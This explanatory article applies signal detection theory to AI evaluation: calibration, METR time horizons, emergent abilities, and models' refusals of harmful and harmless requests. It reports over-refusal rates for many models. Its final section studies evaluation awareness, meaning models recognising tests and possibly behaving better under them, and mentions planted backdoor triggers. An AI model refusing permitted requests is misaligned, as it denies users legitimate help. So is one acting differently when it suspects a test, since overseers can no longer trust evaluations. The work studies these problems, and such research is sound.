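AUC can still mislead because it averages over all cut-offs, including ones that nobody would use. The observer in the table has an AUC of 0.81, while an equal-variance observer with a d' of 1.5 has a higher AUC of 0.86. But if false alarms must stay at 1%, the observer in the table detects 44% of signals and the equal-variance observer only 20%. For a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm, the hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate is the better measure.

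### How psychologists mistook bias for sensitivity

Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015), in *When more data steer us wrong*, describe this kind of error in research on eyewitness memory, deductive reasoning, social psychology and child welfare. Eyewitness researchers often divided the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. This ratio rises when an observer merely becomes stricter, as it does from 1.7 to 22 in the example, and witnesses are less willing to pick anyone when they see the photographs in a line-up one at a time than when they see them all together. The ratio was higher for the one-at-a-time procedure, so many researchers concluded that this procedure was more accurate. Later comparisons of whole ROC curves found no advantage for it, and some favoured showing the photographs together.

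In reasoning research, people appeared to separate valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions were hard to believe. The usual measure was the acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the rate for invalid ones. This difference also changes with the criterion, which is how readily people accept an argument, and ROC curves suggested that believability mostly affects the criterion.

Both findings replicated easily because each replication repeated the same error. More data makes such a result more statistically significant but not more accurate. This is a particular danger with language models, because it is so easy to run more trials.

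### Calibration error

Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first always reports 60% confidence. Its ECE is 0, but its AUC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second reports 99% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.37, but its AUC is 1, and rejecting every answer below 95% confidence would remove all the errors. ECE is the relevant measure if someone will use the confidence as a probability, for instance to calculate an expected loss, while AUC is more relevant if the confidence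 will only be used to rank answers for checking.

### Three models and three rankings

Cacioli's temperature study shows how much the choice of measure can matter with real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. The study treats a right answer as the signal, a wrong answer as its absence, and the answer's average log-probability as the evidence. Sensitivity therefore means how well that log-probability separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, not how many questions the model gets right. The models also took a forced-choice test with four options per question.

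These are the results at temperature 1.0 on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets:

| | AUC | d_a | ECE | Forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 0.836 | 1.45 | not stated | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 instruct | 0.773 | 1.39 | 0.089 | 97.5% |
| Mistral instruct | 0.713 | 1.97 | 0.112 | 94.5% |

AUC, d_a and the forced-choice score each rank a different model first. Instruction tuning hardly changed Llama's d_a, lowered its AUC and greatly raised its forced-choice score. The forced-choice score can differ from the other two because choosing among given answers is a different task, but AUC and d_a describe the same evidence.

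Cacioli emphasises that ECE favours Llama instruct over Mistral while d_a favours Mistral, and concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs only a different criterion. The AUC values are a good reason to doubt this. If the evidence is normally distributed, Mistral's d_a of 1.97 implies an AUC of 0.92, far above the observed 0.713. For the base model, the implied AUC is 0.85, close to the observed 0.836. The assumption of normality therefore fits the base model fairly well but Mistral badly.

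Part of Mistral's high d_a comes from the binning. Cacioli built the ROC curves by sorting the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, which left some bins nearly empty. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, Mistral's d_a fell to between 1.45 and 1.59. The average change was 0.45 for Mistral, but only 0.06 for Llama instruct and 0.01 for the base model. AUC was stable across the two schemes. Cacioli recommends the lower estimates for Mistral, which remove most of its lead.

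The z-ROC slopes at temperature 1.0 ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and the lowest at any temperature was 0.52. All 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature had slopes below 1, so the ordinary d' formula would be unsafe. Cacioli suggests that the evidence for right answers varies more because a model knows some of them well and others barely. But a direct fit of the same ratio gave 1.17 for the base model on TriviaQA, where the slope was 0.78. The two values imply different answers about which distribution is wider, so the slopes are better evidence that the simple model behind d' fails than that either distribution is the wider one. The paper's d_a formula also multiplies z(H) by s, which is correct only if s is the inverse of the ratio the paper defines.

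### Why temperature is not a pure change of criterion

Paying people more for hits or fining them for false alarms shifts their criterion, c, without affecting their eyesight. Cacioli predicted that temperature would do the same to models, shifting c and leaving AUC unchanged. Instead, AUC rose with temperature by 0.071 to 0.146 in all six combinations of model and question set, while accuracy fell. For the base model on TriviaQA, AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points.

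This is possible because temperature changes the answers themselves. Suppose a model gets six questions right and four wrong at a low temperature, and the right answer has the higher log-probability in 18 of the 24 pairs of right and wrong answers, for an AUC of 0.75. At a higher temperature, the model replaces two of the right answers with improbable wrong ones. Suppose the four remaining right answers still have the higher log-probability in 12 of their 16 pairs with the old errors, and in all eight pairs with the new ones. AUC then rises to 20/24, or 0.83, because the added errors are easy to spot.

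In this design, the criterion, c, depends on cut-offs that the experimenter places on the log-probabilities, because the model never decides whether to accept its own answer. The base model's c moved from −2.51 to −1.43 as the temperature rose, which reflects a shift in the evidence rather than a decision to be more careful. Prompting did not isolate the criterion either. A prompt that encouraged caution moved c by at most 0.11, but it also lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and caused some refusals. Stating a base rate, as Laubrock did, comes closer to changing only the criterion because the text under judgment stays the same.

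The scoring program marked about 30% of right answers wrong, which may explain some of the rise in AUC. Cacioli argues that these errors don't affect comparisons between temperatures, since the same questions produce the same wordy answers. But the share of right answers among those marked wrong depends on accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the program misses 24 of them, 55% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it gets 40 right and the program misses 12, the share is 17%. This share therefore shrinks as accuracy falls, which raises AUC even if the evidence doesn't change. When Cacioli varied how closely an answer had to match the accepted ones, AUC moved by no more than 0.007, but near-misses of that kind caused only 11% of the errors.

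Using log-probability as the evidence variable is another weakness, because log-probability reflects fluency as well as correctness. Cacioli found that the log-probabilities of the reference answers were mostly no higher than those of the models' own errors, giving a d_a near 0. Comparing the same reference answers with randomly chosen wrong answers gave a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. The models do have information about which answers are right, but they also assign high probability to their own fluent mistakes. Cacioli had planned to repeat the analysis using only the first token, which might be less affected by fluency, but postponed it.

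### METR's time horizon

A threshold also depends on the response probability that defines it. The best-known example is the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains, the success rate then follows a logistic curve:

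P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. It is not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The slope β determines the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The two horizons can be very far apart:

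| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 0.6 |

The Sonnet figures appear in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The Opus figures come from Alexander Barry's March note for METR (2026), which uses a larger task suite and a corrected fitting method. From Sonnet to Opus, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, so the reported rate of progress between these models depends heavily on which horizon is used.

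Some of the gap arises because the curve has no lapse rate, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Errors in the human times can also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

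The rest reflects real differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the remainder. The 80% horizon therefore describes average success across tasks of a given length, and an agent's success rate on any one of those tasks may be very different. An agent with a modest 80% horizon could still be completely reliable on a large class of long tasks.

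The 50% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that both come from the same two fitted numbers, so a model that improves on its hardest tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon. Barry found that a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results best. For Opus 4.6, that fit gives a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both rank the models in the same order.

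Another problem is that equal ratios of time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from their statistical model. After rescaling, METR's horizons matched these abilities almost perfectly, and more closely than the revised horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where the conversion to human time is poor.

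Critics also question whether the tasks represent real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have headlined its results on more realistic tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long as figures for internal work at OpenAI and Google.

METR accepts much of this. Kwa had already cautioned that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, and that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Kwa considers the rate of growth the most important result, and the evidence for it is stronger. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found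 that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while systematic errors in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

Individual horizons are now very imprecise at the top of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models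 did worse on tasks that required judgment, such as designing a useful AI evaluation, and a single horizon for both kinds of task would hide that difference.

### Sudden abilities and the metric

The choice of measure can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appeared when small language models scored near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the reported cases on a large benchmark used one of two all-or-nothing measures, one of which gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly.

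Suppose an answer has ten tokens and each is right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Per-token accuracy could rise smoothly with model size while the share of fully correct answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement became gradual.

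The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump in performance. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous measures. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability the model gives to the specific wrong options as well as the right one.

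An all-or-nothing measure, such as exact match, is reasonable when only a complete answer is useful. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. But where the score jumps and how steeply depend on the length of the answer, so a sudden rise in exact matches is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### What a report must state

To let a reader check a threshold or a d', a report should give:

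- **The scale:** how the experimenter set the levels, what fixes their order and which range the experiment covered.
- **The trials:** the number of items and samples per item, the exact prompts, the temperature, and whether each trial began in a fresh conversation.
- **The raw counts:** responses and trials at every level, including trials with no signal.
- **The threshold:** the target probability, the curve, the treatment of the guess and lapse rates, and whether the observed responses reached the target.
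- **The sensitivity:** the hit and false-alarm counts, any correction for rates of 0% or 100%, and the variance assumption. For d_a, this includes the evidence variable, the binning and the z-ROC slope.
- **The scoring:** the grader's error rates, measured separately with and without the signal.
- **The interval:** its width and whether the analysis resampled responses, items or families of items.

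## Measuring when models refuse

In a signal detection analysis of refusal, such as the example of Models P and Q, refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a harmless one (over-refusal) as a false alarm.

Safety evaluations often report only the hit rate, but evaluators also need the false-alarm rate to measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Model P refused more harmful requests than Model Q because it had a lower criterion for refusing, not because it was more sensitive.

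*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. On OR-Bench, whose harmless requests sound risky, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 30% of the harmful ones. A difference in criterion could explain the difference between these two models, but not why Airavata-7B did worse than Llama on both counts (41% and 12%) or why Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both (0.8% and 0.2%).

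The correlation between the two error rates across the 21 models was −0.03. It would be strongly negative if the models differed only in criterion, and positive if they differed only in sensitivity, so a value near zero suggests that they differ in both. These error rates can't be converted into d', because a harmless answer to a harmful request counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

### System prompts

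A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether system prompts improve a model's judgment or only change how readily it refuses.

The study used eight families of prompts, each prioritizing one goal, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only name the priority, explicit ones state when it applies, and the clearest ones add what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models received every prompt with the same 850 requests, 600 of them harmful. Three frontier models received far fewer requests.

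Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as a partial η², which is the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain:

| | Criterion (c) | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

The choice of model strongly affected both d' and c, while the choice of prompt mostly affected c. Clarity had no significant effect on d'. Average c fell from 0.55 with the prompts that favour answering to 0.30 with those that favour refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the study's average d' of about 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

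The prompts shifted c more than d', though the contrast is smaller than the table suggests. Average d' was 2.46 for the prompts that favour answering and 2.25 for those that stress evidence, a difference of 0.21, and c shifted by 0.25. But c is half the sum of z(H) and z(F), while d' is their full difference, so it is fairer to double the shift in c before comparing. On that scale, the prompts moved the criterion a little more than twice as far as they moved sensitivity.

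Average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36 with clearer prompts, but this may be because those prompts mention refusal rather than because their instructions are clearer. In most families, the clearest prompts tell the model to refuse or decline in some cases, while none of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse".

The study's evidence on frontier models is its weakest part. Each of these models received only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The set of 28 requests common to all 13 models contains just 8 harmful ones. If a model refuses six of these instead of seven, its d' falls by about 0.4, more than the gap between GPT-6-Astra (3.14) and Claude-Opus-5.5 (2.88). The study therefore can't be used to rank frontier models. Its main finding still holds on those 28 requests, where prompt family had a larger effect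 on c (partial η² = 0.215) than on d' (0.060). The difference is clearest in the ten open models alone (0.360 and 0.063).

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, graded the responses. It sorted each one into one of six categories without seeing the request. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses (69%), while the best of seven graders in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) matched human labels on 95.1% of XSTest responses. At least 19 of the 33 disagreements were between two categories that both count as not refusing, so the low agreement matters less than it seems. But the human check covered only the frontier models' responses.

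A more serious problem is that asking for clarification counted as not refusing, and about a third of all responses were requests for clarification. Suppose a model responds like this:

| | Refuses | Asks for clarification | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 harmless requests | 5 | 25 | 70 |

If only refusals count as responses, the hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, d' is 1.90 and c is +0.70. If questions count too, the rates are 90% and 30%, d' is 1.81 and c is −0.38. The model looks reluctant to refuse under the first rule and too ready to refuse under the second. Under the first rule, a prompt that replaces refusals with questions would raise c even if the model became no more willing to help with anything harmful.

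The same problem arises when a model declines the harmful part of a request and safely helps with the rest. Such partial answers will probably become more common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but gave GPT-5 Thinking "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. An experimenter studying such models should compute d' and c under both counting rules, or keep the categories separate.

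### The effect of a blank image

An input can influence refusal without containing any instructions. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent requests to models that accept images, once as text alone and once with a plain white image attached. The "refusal threshold" in the title is the criterion, c. They used 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench and tested 17 open models in 22 settings, where a setting is a model with its reasoning mode fixed on or off.

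The image clearly shifted c in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero. Ten settings became readier to refuse and seven became less ready. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, with d' and c recomputed from its refusal rates:

| | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | z(F) | z(H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 40.0% | 90.1% | −0.25 | 1.29 | 1.54 | −0.52 |
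| With blank image | 74.1% | 96.8% | 0.65 | 1.85 | 1.21 | −1.25 |

The criterion moved by 0.73 towards refusing. The results on harmless requests show that the image made the model much more likely to refuse requests in general. If evaluators had used only harmful requests, they would have seen the hit rate rise by almost 7 points and concluded that the image made the model safer.

Sensitivity also appears to have fallen by about a third of a unit, but the drop may be an artifact of the equal-variance formula. The line through the two pairs of z-scores (the z-ROC) has a slope of about 0.63, as it would if the evidence of harm varied about 1.6 times as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. In that case, a shift of criterion alone would produce both rows of the table. Two points are not enough to tell whether sensitivity fell or only the criterion shifted.

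In other settings, the clear shift in c is misleading. With the image, Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose slightly, from 3.6% to 4.2%. Its c rose by 0.29, which places it among the seven settings where the model became less ready to refuse, but its d' fell by 0.75, so it mainly became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. More convincingly, both refusal rates clearly changed in 14 settings, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction.

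The controls suggest that the presence of an image matters more than its content. An ordinary photograph shifted c by almost the same amount as the blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 across settings. Zhang and colleagues also tested neutral text of the same length as the image's representation inside the model. They ran this test in 15 settings with a clear shift, and in 11 of them the text had a much smaller effect or the opposite one. In the other four, the image may have shifted c only because it made the prompt longer.

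*Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, a study of human vision, notes that a shift in the criterion c can also start in how an observer encodes the stimulus. Zhang and colleagues could test part of this because their models process a prompt from left to right, so an image placed after the request cannot alter the internal states at the request's words. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with that order. The image must therefore act later in the prompt, although the model could still reassess the request there before deciding.

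Grading is less of a concern here than in the system-prompt study, because a second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of responses and found a clear shift in 18 settings. But all the requests come from one benchmark, and the study did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful. Many may not have, since in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious but only 3.7% of the exchanges were harmful.

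In all 22 settings, the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless text was larger than the change that the image made to either rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they present their result as a refutation of an earlier conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text. Evaluators still cannot assume that refusal rates measured on text alone will hold when users attach images.

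### Models' predictions of their own refusals

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, used signal detection to test whether models can predict their own refusals. Four models read a request and predicted whether they would refuse it, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The signal is the model's later refusal, and the response is a prediction of refusal. A false alarm is a request that the model predicted it would refuse but then answered.

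| | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama's predictions were about as sensitive as Sonnet 4.5's but much less accurate, because it predicted too many refusals. On requests it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time. Sonnet 4 also predicted too many refusals, with 60 false alarms and only 3 misses.

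A model could produce these results without any special access to its internal states, since it could predict most of its refusals by judging how harmful the request looks, as an outside observer would. An experimenter could test for special access by checking whether each model predicts its own refusals better than another model predicts them.

Gondil also found that d' was much lower for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge should show this pattern. If it refuses a request 30% of the time at random, its best prediction is that it will answer, and that prediction is wrong 30% of the time.

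Gondil also concludes that models are rarely undecided, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But most requests appeared in three wordings with one response to each, so their refusal rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Finding requests near 50% would take perhaps 20 samples of each request.

### Refusal as a curve over levels of harm

Gondil's 300 requests covered ten topics at five levels of harm, from clearly safe questions to clearly harmful demands. The study used these levels to sort prediction errors, but they could also be the stimulus levels of a psychometric function for actual refusals.

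The guess rate would be the share of clearly safe requests that the model refuses, and the lapse rate would be the share of clearly harmful ones that it answers. Two models with the same hit rate could have different thresholds, or the same threshold but different slopes.

A curve would also show where refusals change. A new system prompt might move the threshold from "likely harmful" towards "borderline" requests, or it might only raise the guess rate by making the model refuse safe questions at random. With just two sets of requests, both changes would raise the false-alarm rate, so that rate alone could not distinguish them.

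Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"). A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at level 3.95. The threshold almost certainly lies between levels 3 and 4, but the exact figure assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. The slope is even less certain, because no requests lie between the two levels. A better design would add several levels there and draw the requests for every level from the same source. Gondil's level 5 requests come from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, so they may differ from the others in style as well as severity.

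Some existing curves show why the range of levels matters. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse to answer questions when the supplied documents are inadequate, rather than whether they refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions even at the lowest of three intensities, so its 50% threshold lies below the tested range. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), OLMo-3's refusal rates on a four-step scale of harmful intent were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. They never reached 50%, so they give no threshold, and they show little trend.

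### Disagreement about what is harmful

An instrument can measure the brightness of a light, but the harmfulness of a request is a matter of judgment, and careful people disagree about it. Two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* read the same 1,050 exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of the prompts from a safety dataset. Models used as annotators also disagree, and pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026).

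If a share *e* of the labels in each set is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's behaviour, the measured rates are

H' = (1 − e)H + eF

F' = (1 − e)F + eH

This pulls the two rates together and lowers d', most of all for the best models:

| True hit and false-alarm rates | True d' | d' with 5% of labels wrong | d' with 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
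| 95% and 5% | 3.29 | 2.62 | 1.79 |
| 100% and 0% | infinite | 3.29 | 2.07 |

With 15% of the labels wrong, even a model that never makes a mistake would score only 2.07.

Labelling errors distort the results more when harmful requests are rare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a test with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, half of the cases labelled positive are really negative. The measured hit rate then drops to 50%, and d' falls from 1.68 to 0.82.

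Label errors can also raise d' if the model shares them. Suppose annotators label a harmless question about poisons as harmful because of its wording, and the model refuses it for the same reason. The refusal then counts as a hit. This is a particular risk when another language model supplied the labels.

One reply to the objection is that signal detection theory does not require the signal to be a physical fact. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* applies it to people's judgments of whether sentences are acceptable, which no instrument can check. For refusal, d' measures how well a model's behaviour follows a stated set of labels. This measure is meaningful as long as researchers state whose labels they used, but it does not measure the model's general ability to recognise harm.

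Comparisons on the same requests are also more reliable than absolute values. If label errors are unrelated to the models' behaviour, the difference H − F shrinks by the same factor for every model, so their balanced accuracies keep the same order. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that this makes balanced error unusually robust to wrong labels. Evidence that a model has become more likely to refuse hardly depends on the labels. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more requests in both sets when the image was present, so it would still have refused more if annotators had divided the requests differently.

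Wrong labels can shrink measured changes in sensitivity (d') more than measured shifts in criterion (c). If 15% of the labels were wrong, a true change in d' from 2.25 to 2.46 would show up as a change of only about 0.09, while a true shift of 0.25 in c would show up as about 0.16. Wrong labels could therefore make system prompts look less able to improve judgment than they are. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the analysis with each annotator's labels. *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends a similar check for medical AI, along with reporting how well the annotators agree. Experimenters can also keep only the requests that all annotators agree on, but this removes the hard cases and so raises d'.

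### The choice of requests

In real benchmarks, c can depend strongly on the choice of requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, 4.2% of those in XSTest and 2.8% of the prompts in BOLD, a set of ordinary text openings about people and groups. For the same model and the same harmful requests, replacing OR-Bench's harmless requests with BOLD's prompts would raise c by 0.35 and d' by 0.69. That shift in c is larger than any Gupta and Tanwisuth found between two families of system prompts.

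OR-Bench includes its harmless requests because models tend to refuse them. In the blank-image study, Qwen3.5-9B had a c of −1.77 with text alone and reasoning off, which means that it refuses most requests of this kind. An experimenter would need a sample of real requests to estimate whether it refuses too much in everyday use.

Comparing two conditions on the same requests avoids much of this problem. But if the evidence is not normally distributed, the size of the shift in c can still depend on the requests, so a study should report the refusal rates for each set of requests alongside c. Unlike the ability scores in Wang and colleagues' adaptive tests, raw values of d' and c do not account for differences in difficulty when models receive different requests.

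## Measuring responses to test cues and planted triggers

A model's behaviour should depend on how harmful a request is, but not on signals such as test cues and planted triggers. A test cue is anything in a prompt that suggests someone is testing the model, such as a multiple-choice format or a customer whose email address ends in "example.com". A planted trigger is a phrase or condition that someone has trained the model to respond to with a particular behaviour, such as switching from English to French.

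For either kind of trigger, an experimenter can measure whether the model can distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether it mentions the trigger, and whether its behaviour changes. The change in behaviour matters most for safety testing, because if a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the test overstates how well it will behave in use. The results are still valid if the model can recognise tests but behaves the same way in them.

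### Telling tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise tests. The usual starting point is a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends. Needham and colleagues gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to identify which came from tests. The best AUC was 0.83 overall (0.5 is chance) and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools.

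Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, at 0.89, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87. GPT-5.4 reached 0.83, and the lowest scores were 0.76. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model tested did best. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to a d' of about 1.7. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a model with that sensitivity would recognise about two-thirds of tests, while a model with an AUC of 0.76 would recognise about 39%.

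These scores are meant to show the best a model can do when asked. For each model, the researchers chose from 20 questions the set of up to five that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions to which the model answers "evaluation". Using Needham and colleagues' fixed set instead lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

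The model that wrote the real transcripts also affects how test-like they seem. In a separate experiment, six models judged real transcripts from all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. If the tests and the real conversations come from different models, a judge can therefore tell them apart partly by the writer's style.

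Smaller open models are less sensitive. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819. Instruction tuning raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07, and reasoning made no reliable difference.

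Much of this performance depends on format. Benchmark questions usually look formal and real chats look casual, so a model can separate them by format alone. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a second set of prompts in which format and purpose vary independently. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance.

The cues worth testing may change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain their classifications. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In models with 12 billion or more, they made up about 60%, and most of the rest was familiarity with known benchmarks or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Although a model's stated reasons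 may not be its real ones, these results suggest that an experimenter who varies only the format could find a clear threshold in a small model and miss the cues that affect a larger one.

### Ways of asking and their false alarms

Direct questions produce many false alarms, in which a model labels real use as a test. In Li and colleagues' six-model experiment, models answered "evaluation" about half the time when asked about real transcripts. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models gave a 15% to 55% probability of being in a test even when the system prompt told them they were deployed. Writing the context in the style of an AI researcher raised that probability by 13 to 27 percentage points.

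AUC doesn't change if a question makes every transcript seem equally more test-like. But the question may affect ambiguous transcripts more than clear ones, and then the AUC changes too.

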